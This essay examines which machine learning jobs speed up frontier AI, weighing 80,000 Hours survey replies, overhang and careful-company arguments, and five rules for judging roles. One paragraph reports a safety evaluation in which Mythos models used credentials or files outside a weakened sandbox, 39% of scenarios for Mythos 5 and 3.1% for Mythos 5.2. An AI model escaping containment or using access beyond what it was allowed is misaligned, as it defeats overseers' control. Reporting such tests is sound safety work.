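# Which machine learning jobs advance AI capabilities, and what career advisers say about research and applied work

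## What it means to advance AI capabilities

An AI system's capabilities are the things it can do, such as writing working software or finding a flaw in a contract. Advancing them means building systems that do these things better than before, or do things no earlier system could. Chip designers, researchers who plan training runs and contractors who grade chatbots' answers all contribute to this. Many other engineers apply existing models and methods in shops, banks and hospitals.

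People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe often want to know which of these jobs bring it closer. They worry mostly that faster progress leaves less time to learn how to make very powerful AI safe, though informed people dispute whether speed does harm on balance. Many of them turn for advice to 80,000 Hours, a charity that helps people find careers that do good. Its *About* page describes risks from advanced AI as likely the most pressing current issue. The charity makes the argument about time in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). A frontier AI company trains models at or near the highest level of general capability.

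Some of the people asking already work at such companies. Jacob Coxon was a researcher who trained new models at Anthropic, which makes Claude. He resigned in September 2026 and left the industry, Financial Express reported in *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). By the end of November, the charity's advice had become more urgent. In *It’s still up to us in 2027*, Luisa Rodriguez (2026) asked listeners who could work on AI safety to apply for several jobs before Christmas.

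The best models are already very capable. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174 on an index that combines many tests, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, asked to design an operating system, ran more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a system that boots. Only five companies have been able to afford to develop a cutting-edge model, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, lead the others, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026).

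### How companies make and sell a leading model

The work starts with hardware. Training a large model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, and graphics processing units (GPUs) can do many of them at once. Chip designers, network engineers and data centre technicians work at this stage, often for firms that train no leading model themselves, such as Broadcom, which produces Google's custom AI chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States.

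Developers then gather training data, such as text, images, audio and computer code, much of it from the internet. Their staff remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes this work as labour-intensive. Data engineers build the software for sorting and filtering, and data workers label examples by hand.

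Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. A language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and after its errors the training program slightly adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections inside the model. Over billions or trillions of examples, the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and at that scale faults are constant. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* traces faults through hardware, networks and software, answers calls on evenings and weekends during launches, and runs experiments to make training more efficient. Anthropic wants someone who would enjoy dividing their time about evenly between research and engineering. OpenAI's *Training Performance Engineer* looks for places where chips are underused, so that the company can train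 "larger, more capable models with the same compute budget".

Pretraining produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into something people want to use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and the training program strengthens whatever earned a high score. The score may come from human preferences: people compare or rate answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings so it can score far more answers than people could. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Reward Models Training* builds the systems for this. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer without a human judge.

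Reinforcement learning runs at the leading companies are now large projects. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra* joins a team that decides which improvements go into the final run of a new model and then spends its time "babysitting and scaling" that run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier capability gains came mostly from bigger models and more pretraining, while those since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

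Throughout this work, developers train a model, test it and train it again until the results satisfy them. Some tests measure skill and others check for danger. Before Anthropic released the model underlying Fable 5.2 and the less restricted Mythos 5.2, three outside organisations examined it: the UK government's AI Security Institute, the nonprofit METR, and Frontier Design. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

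Testing jobs can be closely related to training jobs, because once a program can score attempts at a task, developers can use the same scores to train a model on it. For example, the team for OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* role builds the training signal for new abilities as well as evaluations.

A finished model then has to answer users, a stage called serving or inference. Every answer takes computing power, and models that reason through intermediate steps use more. The job board hotfix.jobs lists an Anthropic opening for a "Staff Software Engineer, Inference" to route requests from millions of users among different kinds of chip and add machines as demand rises. Anthropic charges by the token, a fragment of a word. TechRadar reports that Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a fifth less than the previous version.

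Products are the last stage. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, safety filters and web access. Another company can also send requests from its own software to a frontier company's model and build, say, a customer service chatbot without training anything. Designers, salespeople, software engineers and some machine learning specialists work at this stage. OpenAI's *Machine Learning Engineer, API Multicloud* helps large customers adapt OpenAI's models to their own uses, beginning with customers on Amazon's cloud, and passes what the team learns back into OpenAI's post-training systems. Developers keep updating a model with feedback long after its release, so work on products can lead back to earlier stages.

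### Capability research and applied ML engineering

Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that if AI companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do now, and businesses could keep finding new uses for them. She is describing what a slowdown would involve, but the same distinction separates work that makes models more powerful from work that applies existing ones.

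Capability research is work meant to make the most capable AI systems better, or cheaper to improve, in ways that go beyond what anyone could do before. For example, one of the sample projects for Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* role is to compare how efficiently different versions of the Transformer, the network design behind most leading models, use computing power. An engineer might train small models of two designs on the same data and record how much computation each needs to reach the same accuracy. If one design needs a tenth less computation, and the saving holds for full-size models, the company can make its next model more capable with the same chips.

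Applied machine learning (ML) engineering uses existing models and methods to build a product or solve a particular problem, without trying to improve the methods. In March 2026, Depop, a second-hand clothes marketplace with more than 35 million users, advertised such a job, *Senior Machine Learning Engineer, Recommendations*. A common kind of recommender represents each garment and each shopper as a list of numbers, chosen so that shoppers are close to items they are likely to buy, and shows each shopper the closest items. Depop's engineer builds the software that trains, tests and monitors such models, and keeps them fast enough for a phone app. If the work goes well, more shoppers find clothes they like, but it doesn't help frontier companies build more capable AI.

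Both of these engineers train models and run experiments in the same programming language. Both also make AI systems better at something, so neither training nor improvement distinguishes their work. In its introduction to *Anonymous advice*, a collection of replies from 11 unnamed experts, 80,000 Hours takes advancing capabilities to mean making AI systems better at some specific skills. Depop's engineer does that for one narrow skill. The definition of capability research is stricter because it covers only the most capable systems and only what is new.

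The requirement of novelty excludes some impressive work, such as distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, often at very low cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly advance the best models, because the stronger model must already exist. It can, however, spread their abilities to many more developers.

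Job titles don't reliably distinguish the two kinds of work. Depop and Anthropic both advertise for machine learning engineers, and Anthropic's *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Virtual Collaborator* designs practice settings in which Claude learns office work by reinforcement learning. "Scientist" is no more reliable, since Etsy, which owns Depop, uses the title *Senior Applied Scientist I, Recommendations Ranking* for someone who works on what shoppers see. People without "research" in their title can also be closely involved in building a frontier model. Anthropic's *Machine Learning Systems Engineer, RL Engineering* role requires four years of software experience, and the engineer may spend a week investigating why a training run has slowed down or writing a fast version of an algorithm that a researcher has proposed. Anthropic tells applicants that the work will "directly enable breakthroughs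 in AI capabilities and safety".

### First-order and second-order effects

A job's first-order effect is what the work directly adds to the capability of the best models. When the Transformer comparison reveals a better design and the company adopts it, the improvement in the next model is a first-order effect.

A job's second-order effect is what the work adds to capabilities indirectly, through revenue, investment, data, imitation or the job market. A developer who builds a popular app on top of Claude doesn't change Claude, but every use of the app sends Anthropic money, which it can spend on its next training run. The app's success may also persuade investors to back AI companies, or rivals to build something similar. These effects may be negligible. A single job can have both first- and second-order effects. OpenAI's cloud engineer, for example, improves the post-training tools and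 also brings in paying customers.

One expert consulted by 80,000 Hours used "first-order" and "second-order" more broadly. The expert said the first-order effect of capability work was to hasten disaster, while its second-order effects included benefits such as a chance to influence the culture among capability researchers. The narrower sense covers only effects on capability, so two people can agree about a job's first-order effect and still disagree about whether the job does harm.

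Both kinds of effect work through the five inputs to AI progress: computing power, algorithms, data, skilled labour and money. Algorithms are the methods for training and running a model, including the network's design and the rule for adjusting its weights during training. Skilled labour has so far meant mainly researchers and engineers, though AI systems now do part of their work. The mix of inputs varies by stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining mainly uses computing power and data, while post-training needs less computing power and a great deal of labour, though artificially generated data is beginning to reduce the labour needed.

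The inputs can partly substitute for one another. A method that halves the computation a training run needs helps that run about as much as doubling the chips. Money, unlike the other inputs, matters only for what it buys. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a developer starting from scratch needs hundreds of millions of dollars, and an essay in Second Thoughts puts the price of a cutting-edge model in the billions. Even that may not be enough. The essay lists Meta among the five companies able to pay, but says Meta had never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model, and attributes this to dysfunction and turnover among its leaders.

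## The case that capability research is risky and applied work is not

The distinction between capability research and applied ML engineering matters to job seekers because of an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Reaching very powerful AI sooner raises the risk of catastrophe.
2. Capability research brings very powerful AI sooner.
3. Applying existing methods does not bring it sooner, to first order.
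4. The second-order effects of applying existing methods are small.
5. So a person worried about the risk should avoid capability research and need not avoid applied work.

People who use the argument usually take "very powerful AI" to mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as a person, or something even stronger.

Premises 1 and 2 support the claim that capability research is risky, and premises 3 and 4 support the claim that applied work is not. A person can accept one claim without the other. Someone who believes that every successful AI product draws more money into the race for stronger models rejects premise 4 and would avoid both kinds of job. Someone who thinks the speed of progress makes no difference to safety rejects premise 1, so this argument gives them no reason to avoid either.

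The conclusion also depends on two unlisted assumptions. The first is that one person's work makes enough difference to matter. The second is that the job's benefits, such as the skills it teaches or the influence it brings, don't outweigh the harm. Some experts who seem to reject premise 1 are questioning these assumptions instead.

### Where the argument appears

The forum post *Request* states premises 1 and 2 bluntly. Its author calls pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social", expects it to contribute significantly to the destruction of everything the author loves, and asks the people doing it to stop. The request is aimed at people who advance capabilities directly and for their own sake. It excludes alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and whose work sometimes advances capabilities as an unwanted side effect.

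Joe Rogero wrote *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025) for software engineers. It appeared on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. He argued that without an ironclad method of alignment, frontier capability research hastens extinction, and that joining it is, by strong default, one of the gravest mistakes a person can make. A reader asked about engineers elsewhere. The reader thought that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic would end up furthering the company's central mission, but that refusing jobs outside the frontier companies and the AI divisions of the largest technology firms achieved very little. Rogero replied that he chiefly advises against work that brings superintelligence closer. He wrote that people can argue about secondary effects, but that ordinary usefulness is generally good and it's fine to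 earn money by providing it.

That reply accepts premise 3 and leaves premise 4 open. A forum comment on *Anonymous advice*, the 80,000 Hours survey, goes further. Its writer expects approximately no first-order risk from an engineer at an organisation that only uses existing techniques to build consumer features, and calls the second-order effects, such as a slight change in the market for ML engineers, pretty trivial. The writer makes an exception for engineers whose systems are aimed at the inputs to AI, such as cheaper chips or better algorithms. An engineer who uses off-the-shelf machine learning to improve the layout of AI chips would fall under this exception.

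Expert 6, an anonymous respondent to the survey, held a similar view. Expert 6 told 80,000 Hours to scrutinize first any work that removes a plausible bottleneck on the way to AGI, especially work that makes it more efficient to train large models that understand the world. This expert thought a project that applies machine learning to a real-world problem deserves less scrutiny, because its main effects are probably on that problem and on the career of whoever does it.

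None of these writers offers measurements to support premise 3, but measurements are hardly necessary. If applied work by definition leaves the methods unchanged, it can't directly improve the best models. There is more doubt about whether a particular job fits that definition, which takes some rules to decide, and about whether the indirect effects are as small as premise 4 requires.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, said in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, that hundreds of people, maybe the low thousands, were directly advancing the frontier in ways he considered actively dangerous. He said that someone building something related to AI almost anywhere else might still do some harm but would contribute orders of magnitude less to this problem. He cited no count to support the figure, which is more than two years old. If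 it is even roughly right, the argument gives most ML engineers little reason to change jobs, because they were never in that group.

In its 2024 career review, 80,000 Hours counted many more roles than Mowshowitz did. It judged that the overwhelming majority of roles at frontier AI companies probably speed up progress, including those in sales, design, human resources and fundraising. The two differ mostly because Mowshowitz counted people who do the work directly, while the charity also counted those who make the company more successful. Premise 4 can therefore hold for a clothes marketplace and fail for a product team at OpenAI, even if both teams apply existing models in the same way.

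Premise 2 is the least disputed, though opinion about which research matters most has changed. The charity's review said that scaling up (training larger models with more computing power and data) probably contributed the most, and that fine-tuning and other work after pretraining was less likely to contribute directly. By early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* attributed a growing share of the gains to post-training, so premise 2 now covers more jobs than it seemed to in 2024.

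### What the experts said about speed

Informed people disagree about premise 1. Knowing this, 80,000 Hours asked the 22 people it thought best informed whether someone who wants to reduce the risk should take roles that also advance capabilities. Eleven answered, and by mid-2023 the charity had published their replies in full, without names.

A headcount of 11 people whom one organisation picked from among those it respected is weak evidence of expert opinion in general. The charity did think the answers fairly represented the range of views among all 22. The answers are also old, although the experts' reasons have held up better than the numbers. Expert 11 mentions GPT-4 in a way that suggests OpenAI had not yet released it.

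Experts 3, 5 and 9 were firmly against. Expert 3 expected that if AGI arrives well before anyone knows how to aim it, humanity will probably destroy itself, because people can't coordinate well enough to stop the most mistakenly optimistic developers. Expert 5 saw no plan for surviving AGI and objected above all to publishing advances, releasing models openly and making AI companies look profitable. This expert advised taking a job at a company that does none of these things and doesn't advance state-of-the-art capabilities. Expert 9 thought alignment was unlikely to be ready in time, so any marginal slowdown of capabilities was worthwhile.

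Experts 8, 10 and 11 were much more willing to see worried people take such jobs. Expert 8 found the boundary between capabilities and safety too fuzzy to guide most decisions, and expected important safety insights to come from fields that look like capabilities today. Expert 10 thought that one engineer's contribution is usually small and that better safety research, influence and experience can easily outweigh it. Expert 11 thought that, of the factors people can change, the one that most affects the risk is whether the first two to five companies to build transformative AI (systems powerful enough to remake society) can deal with one another and the public in good faith. Someone who improves those relations may therefore do more good than harm even while working on capabilities.

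Expert 11 suggested that a contribution would be large enough to justify the job if it lowered by 1%, without deception, one company's estimate of the probability that a rival would betray it after getting transformative AI first. A reduction of 0.1% might be too small, and 10% would be more than enough. It's hard to see how anyone would measure this, and Expert 11 advised people who can't judge their own effect on relationships between companies to stay out of capability research.

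These three experts disagree with premise 1 less than their conclusions suggest. Expert 10 says that speeding up capabilities is bad, all else equal. Expert 11 thinks that an employee whose insight would bring AGI six months closer would probably do harm by revealing it to the company. Only Expert 8 comes close to rejecting the premise, but disputes only the size of the harm, saying that shortening the time available "today" doesn't sacrifice "that much safety" compared with being better placed when the critical period comes. The group mostly doubts that one person's share of the harm exceeds the good the same person could do from inside.

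The other five fall in between. Expert 7 thought some capability research was worth doing despite its downsides, but recommended scepticism by default. Expert 2 defended areas of safety research that are closely tied to capabilities. Expert 1 wished the companies would slow down, but did not think capability work was obviously harmful. Expert 6 judged that published work on the main bottlenecks was probably harmful on balance, "but not obviously so". Expert 4 saw arguments of similar weight in both directions. If AGI arrives sooner, there is less time for research and regulation, and for concerned employees to reach positions of influence. But fewer organisations may be building AGI when the most dangerous moment comes, which would make agreement among them easier.

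### How much a year is worth

Expert 3 gave the clearest reason why time matters. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study, or 10 years with one, and the world has five years after the first AGI before somebody causes a disaster. Some research has to happen in sequence, so adding people later can't make up for a late start.

Expert 3 did not take the calculation further, but it can be extended by assuming that research proceeds at a steady pace. If AGI is *T* years away, researchers complete a fraction *T*/20 of the work before it arrives. The rest takes 10 × (1 − *T*/20) years once AGI exists and has to fit into five years, so *T* must be at least 10. If AGI arrives in exactly ten years, half the work is done beforehand and the other half takes the full five years. If it arrives in nine, the remaining work takes five and a half years, which is six months too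 long.

The same sum shows what a sceptic has to believe. Suppose that research goes ten times faster with an AGI to study, so that the whole problem takes two years. Then it fits into the five-year window even if nobody starts beforehand, and the lost year costs nothing. Much of the dispute over premise 1 comes down to this ratio, and Expert 9 described the optimistic side of it: some organisations think alignment is mainly an engineering problem that more advanced models will make easier to study. (Expert 9 considered people who act on that view extremely irresponsible.)

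Rob Wiblin, interviewing Mowshowitz for 80,000 Hours, raised the optimists' claim that safety research can't get far without more dangerous models. Mowshowitz replied that people can't say this and also say that alignment is already making good progress. That reply seems too quick, because someone could hold that progress is good now precisely because models have improved, and Wiblin had more or less said so. But optimists do need to show that today's models are not enough to keep researchers busy for the next few years. Expert 6, who gave the optimistic view some weight, conceded that a lot of alignment research, including theoretical work and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), doesn't need more capable models.

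Nobody knows the real values of these quantities. A one-month delay would decide the outcome only if safety research were otherwise going to miss its deadline by less than a month, so its value depends on how likely that is. Any single delay therefore adds a small probability of a very large benefit. People who expect safety research to finish decades early or decades late should care much less about a month than people who expect it to finish close to the deadline.

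Slowing the whole field is also different from the slowdown that one job seeker can cause. Wiblin understood Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to think that a general slowdown would be good, but that it's unclear whether slowing things a little in one place or another achieves much. Someone can therefore accept premise 1 as written and still doubt that turning down a job at one company will delay the first AGI, since the other companies carry on.

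More recent arguments have focused on how likely catastrophe is. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said he finds catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. He expects developers to see problems coming, and thinks they can already work by trial and error on the main underlying challenges, such as supervising systems that are better than humans at a task. Some risk remains that methods that worked earlier will fail once AI is able to take over. Wiblin objected that success in aligning current models isn't strong evidence about superhuman ones.

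If Shah is right, losing a month does less harm than Experts 3 and 9 feared. Speed could still be harmful, though. He thinks getting safety work done among the competing constraints of a frontier company is now harder than knowing what work to do, and hurrying is unlikely to make that easier. Others moved the opposite way in 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff in October to leave the frontier companies, and Rodriguez's November request that people apply for safety jobs before Christmas makes sense only if a few weeks matter.

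### The argument from unused computing power

One objection is that slowing research would not give the world the time it needs to prepare. Progress depends on chips as well as algorithms. If researchers hold back while factories keep producing chips, the supply of computing power grows beyond what anyone has yet used to train a model. When training resumes, developers can use it to jump ahead all at once. People call this unused potential a hardware overhang, or compute overhang.

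Quarterly additions to computing capacity have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. If developers trained no larger models for two years and chip production kept up that pace, quarterly additions would grow to about six times their starting level (2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25). Developers who had expected to increase the size of their training runs 2.5-fold twice in succession could then make both increases at once. The halt would still have gained two years, but society would have had no chance to get used to the intermediate models, and safety researchers would have had no chance to study them. They would have lost the period that 80,000 Hours considers especially valuable, when models closely resemble the dangerous ones without being dangerous themselves.

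Expert 6 made the related argument that if companies spend more on large models now, they have less room to increase spending suddenly when AGI is near, so progress at that stage may be slower. OpenAI has argued more broadly that building AI quickly and releasing it in steps lets society adapt. The charity noted in its review that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was at the same time pursuing large ventures to produce more computing power, which would enlarge the overhang that is a danger according to this argument. The charity took this as a reason to doubt Altman's sincerity, but pointed out that the general argument could still be sound.

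The main reply is that companies build chips because AI developers want them. RobertM, who helps run LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, argues in *All of RobertM's Comments + Replies* that events support this, because demand for AI has affected chip production and companies have started building and restarting nuclear power plants to supply nearby data centres. If a halt in training removed the reason to buy chips, production would grow more slowly and the overhang would be smaller than a simple projection implies.

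This weakens the objection but doesn't refute it. People would keep using existing models during a halt, which also takes chips, and a company could later use some of those chips for training. The size of an overhang would therefore depend on how long the pause lasts, whether it covers chip production, and how much demand comes from using models. Another LessWrong user, replying to RobertM, complained that people treat overhang as a decisive argument when it is a reason to check the numbers in a particular proposal. That seems fair. Mowshowitz, who wants progress to slow, also gives the overhang argument some weight.

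The overhang argument favours research on algorithms, which puts existing chips to use, over designing faster chips, which adds to the overhang. Anyone who uses it to defend a job improving training methods therefore has more reason than usual to worry about a job at a chipmaker. It also justifies the algorithms job only if the benefit of smoother progress exceeds the harm of earlier progress. Expert 6, who raised the point about spending, still advised people to avoid work on the main bottlenecks unless it had a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards.

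### The argument that a careful company should lead

A second objection is that it matters who builds AGI as well as when. A forum user asked Benjamin Hilton, who compiled the survey while at 80,000 Hours, why anyone worried about AI should consider joining a leading developer when they wouldn't join an oil company or the project that built the atomic bomb. He thought the comparison failed because it's unclear whether capability advances are good or bad overall, and because a cautious developer at the front of the field might well make catastrophe much less likely. He added that such an organisation could also be among the most harmful in the world.

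In its review, 80,000 Hours describes how a careful leading AI company might help. It could test its own models for danger and warn others credibly, use early systems to speed up safety research, press governments for useful rules, or merge with rivals to keep a dangerous system from being released. It could also set an example. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy", a set of commitments about what precautions to take as models become more capable, and over the following year OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar frameworks, apparently influenced by Anthropic's. All of this works better, or only works, if the company is at the cutting edge. If the company is responsible enough, helping it in general could therefore reduce the risk, even though powerful AI would arrive earlier.

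Under this objection, premise 1 could still hold for the field as a whole, but it would not settle the matter for every employer. The objection depends on strong assumptions, most obviously that outsiders can tell which company is careful. The charity's review gave reasons for doubt in OpenAI's case. The company's board dismissed Altman in 2023 for alleged dishonesty, and he returned after employees threatened to leave. In 2024 several senior safety staff resigned, reportedly because their team had not received the fifth of OpenAI's computing power that the company had publicly promised it. OpenAI then dissolved the team. The review also warned that every frontier company faces the same commercial pressure to build stronger models quickly, which pushes companies with different intentions towards similar behaviour.

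Expert 3 raised the more general problem that if several teams each believe they can recognise an unsafe system and hold it back, the outcome depends on the most mistaken team. In a hypothetical case where each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. One very careful company reduces this risk only slightly if the other four continue. It helps much more if its lead lets it stop the others or persuade them to wait, which is why supporters of the argument care so much about the size of the lead.

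When Wiblin asked for the best case for going faster, Mowshowitz said that races between companies are extremely harmful, so one might want the leading company, or a small group, to be as far ahead as possible, with time and resources to spare for safety. He didn't accept the conclusion, and the industry in late 2026 doesn't obviously fit the argument. Anthropic's five-point lead over OpenAI on a combined index doesn't translate directly into months, but nothing about it suggests that Anthropic could stop for a year and still be ahead.

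A company's progress may also speed up its rivals or slow them down. It can spur them to race, or reach them through leaks and published research. But as the charity noted, the companies compete for the same chips, investors and staff, so an engineer who joins one is unavailable to the others. Someone convinced by the careful-company argument therefore has a reason to join one particular company, not whichever frontier company makes an offer. Mowshowitz rejected even the version in which a responsible person joins a less responsible company to improve it from within. He doubted that people should trust themselves to carry out such a plan, though he thought someone could reasonably consider Anthropic after looking closely into what it does.

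### Harm from using AI

In a different tradition, common in AI ethics and regulation, people worry mainly about how AI is used, for example in surveillance, weapons, and unfair decisions about jobs, loans, welfare or bail. Someone with these concerns might worry more about an engineer who installs a standard face-recognition system for a repressive police force than about a researcher who finds a cheaper way to train language models.

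The European Union's AI Act of 2024 largely takes this approach. It bans certain practices, such as collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build face-recognition databases. It classes other uses as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan, and sets requirements for the companies that supply and use such systems. But it exempts systems and models built solely for scientific research, and most research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. An engineer at a recruitment firm may therefore have more rules to follow than a researcher whose new training method is never used outside the laboratory, which is close to the reverse of the advice in the five-step argument.

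The reversal is only partial, because the Act also regulates general-purpose models directly. It places extra duties on developers of the most capable models, whatever the models are used for, and presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act also excludes systems for purely military purposes, so people worried about weapons have had to raise their objections elsewhere. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, which applied image recognition to footage from US military drones, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

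Applied work can also do serious harm without anyone intending it. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described in *Science* a program that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra medical help. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, which they used as a measure of illness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program ranked Black patients as less in need. Obermeyer's team calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

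The program's developers were clearly doing applied ML, since they used familiar methods on a practical problem and did not improve the best AI models. Premise 3 is true of their work, and premise 4 very probably is too. But the premises concern only whether a job speeds up the arrival of very powerful AI, so "little risk" in this argument means little risk of speeding it up. Expert 6 told 80,000 Hours that an applied project's impact on the real-world problem probably matters more than its effect on AGI. This point applies to bad impacts as well as good ones.

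The two traditions also rank harms differently. Expert 6 mentioned the misuse of AI as something to consider but observed that people generally regard it as a lesser threat to humanity's survival. Someone who gives extinction overwhelming weight will think even a slight acceleration of AGI matters far more than a biased hospital program. Someone who finds the extinction scenarios speculative will worry more about the hospital program, because the patients it passed over were already ill. An engineer who takes both concerns seriously can use the five-step argument to rule out some jobs, but still has to ask of each remaining job who will use the system and whom they will use it on.

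## Rules for drawing the line

Someone who accepts the five-step argument still has to decide whether a particular job counts as capability research. Advisers use at least five rules to decide this, often several at once.

### Five rules

The employer rule is to avoid companies trying to build AGI, whatever the job. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, told researchers who had learned from him that safety work at these companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough. He has a stake in this advice, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that develops AI meant to be safe by design, and wrote that it lacks people like them. 80,000 Hours has a softer rule, which is to avoid most jobs at frontier companies, including operations, unless the applicant trusts the leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping it. It exempts jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic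 risks, such as alignment research or protecting a model's weights from theft. The forum post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* opposes even the safety jobs, and its author complained to 80,000 Hours about listings for work such as IT support.

The novelty rule is to avoid work that beats the state of the art, the best result so far. Expert 11 in the 80,000 Hours survey applied it to small companies, saying that work on "rudimentary" capabilities there is probably fine if it doesn't advance the state of the art. Under this rule, spending six months studying reinforcement learning or rebuilding a published model to see how it works does no harm.

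The input rule is based on what the work's output is used for. In its narrow form, people should avoid work that makes chips, algorithms or training cheaper or better. A contributor to *Will working here advance AGI?*, a forum thread where software developers ask about particular employers, extended the rule to nearly everything AI developers need, including operating systems, issue-trackers and compilers (programs that turn code into instructions for a chip). But the contributor excused many people from it, saying that someone who has spent three years getting good at compilers should carry on if that is the best way for them to earn a living, because a higher income gives a worried person more influence.

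The bottleneck rule is Expert 6's advice to be most wary of work on whatever is holding AGI back, chiefly the efficient training of large models with "world understanding" (roughly, a general grasp of how things work rather than one narrow skill). Expert 6's examples were better network designs, optimisers and hardware, and training with less precise arithmetic. Such work may matter less if it suits only today's chips and models, or if others are doing nearly the same thing. Expert 6 didn't count most academic machine learning as bottleneck work, and told students not to worry about their projects.

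The disclosure rule is based on who gets to see the work. Expert 5 said, "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." Expert 5 objected to publishing advances, releasing models, sharing source code, and even drawing attention to the techniques behind a secret advance. Ideally, an applicant should get a clear statement from the employer that its research will always be closed, and avoid colleagues who will be unhappy if they can't publish.

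In *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, Rob Bensinger writes up the views of Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bensinger argues that researchers should stop capability work for now, and that those who won't should at least publish nothing. That rules out even announcements that omit the method, since, as a reader of the essay pointed out, knowing that something is possible is often the first step to doing it. Secret work still brings AGI closer because information leaks, but possibly by much less.

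### Four invented people

Four hypothetical workers serve as examples. The first uses standard methods to detect fraud at a bank. The second is a university researcher who publishes a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, and has shown that it saves computation in small models. The third maintains the payroll software at a frontier AI company. The fourth works for a start-up that has no plans to build AGI. He writes GPU code that performs a common step in training language models faster than any previously published code, and the start-up puts it online for anyone to use.

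| Person | Employer | Novelty | Input | Bottleneck | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud-detection engineer, bank | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| Optimiser researcher, university | Fine | Avoid | Avoid | Unclear | Avoid |
| Payroll engineer, frontier AI company | Avoid | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| GPU programmer, start-up | Fine | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid |

The bank engineer is the only one whose work doesn't count as advancing capabilities under any of the five rules, and even her case depends on how the novelty rule defines "state of the art". If her system catches more fraud than any other bank's, she has beaten the state of the art in fraud detection. The rule makes sense only if the term means the general abilities of the best models. Otherwise, it would wrongly count every engineer who is unusually good at a narrow job as advancing capabilities.

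The payroll engineer fails only the employer rule, because it is the only rule in the table based on the organisation. Her software would do the same thing at the bank, so flagging her is a mistake if only first-order effects count, though defenders of the rule can point to her second-order effects. Expert 9 thought applicants should look at the team and the type of work as well as the organisation, since some companies known for capability work have teams that care about alignment, and some that talk a lot about safety have large teams speeding up capabilities. The disclosure column covers only what each person releases. Expert 5 also ruled out employers that push the edge of capabilities, so the full advice would exclude the payroll engineer too.

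The employer rule works less well for the researcher and the GPU programmer. Both pass it, even though any frontier company could download their work and try it within hours. Adding more employers to the list helps only a little. 80,000 Hours notes that many of its concerns also apply to AI work at Apple and Amazon and to chip companies such as Nvidia, but it wouldn't be sensible to list every university with a computer science department.

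### How much a new method matters

The novelty rule covers both the researcher and the programmer, but it doesn't distinguish large advances from small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) swapped out one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much computation the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes, including the choice of optimiser, cut the computation needed by less than half, and some common adjustments made almost no difference.

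Gains also shrank when the researchers combined them. Multiplying the separate results predicted that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9.

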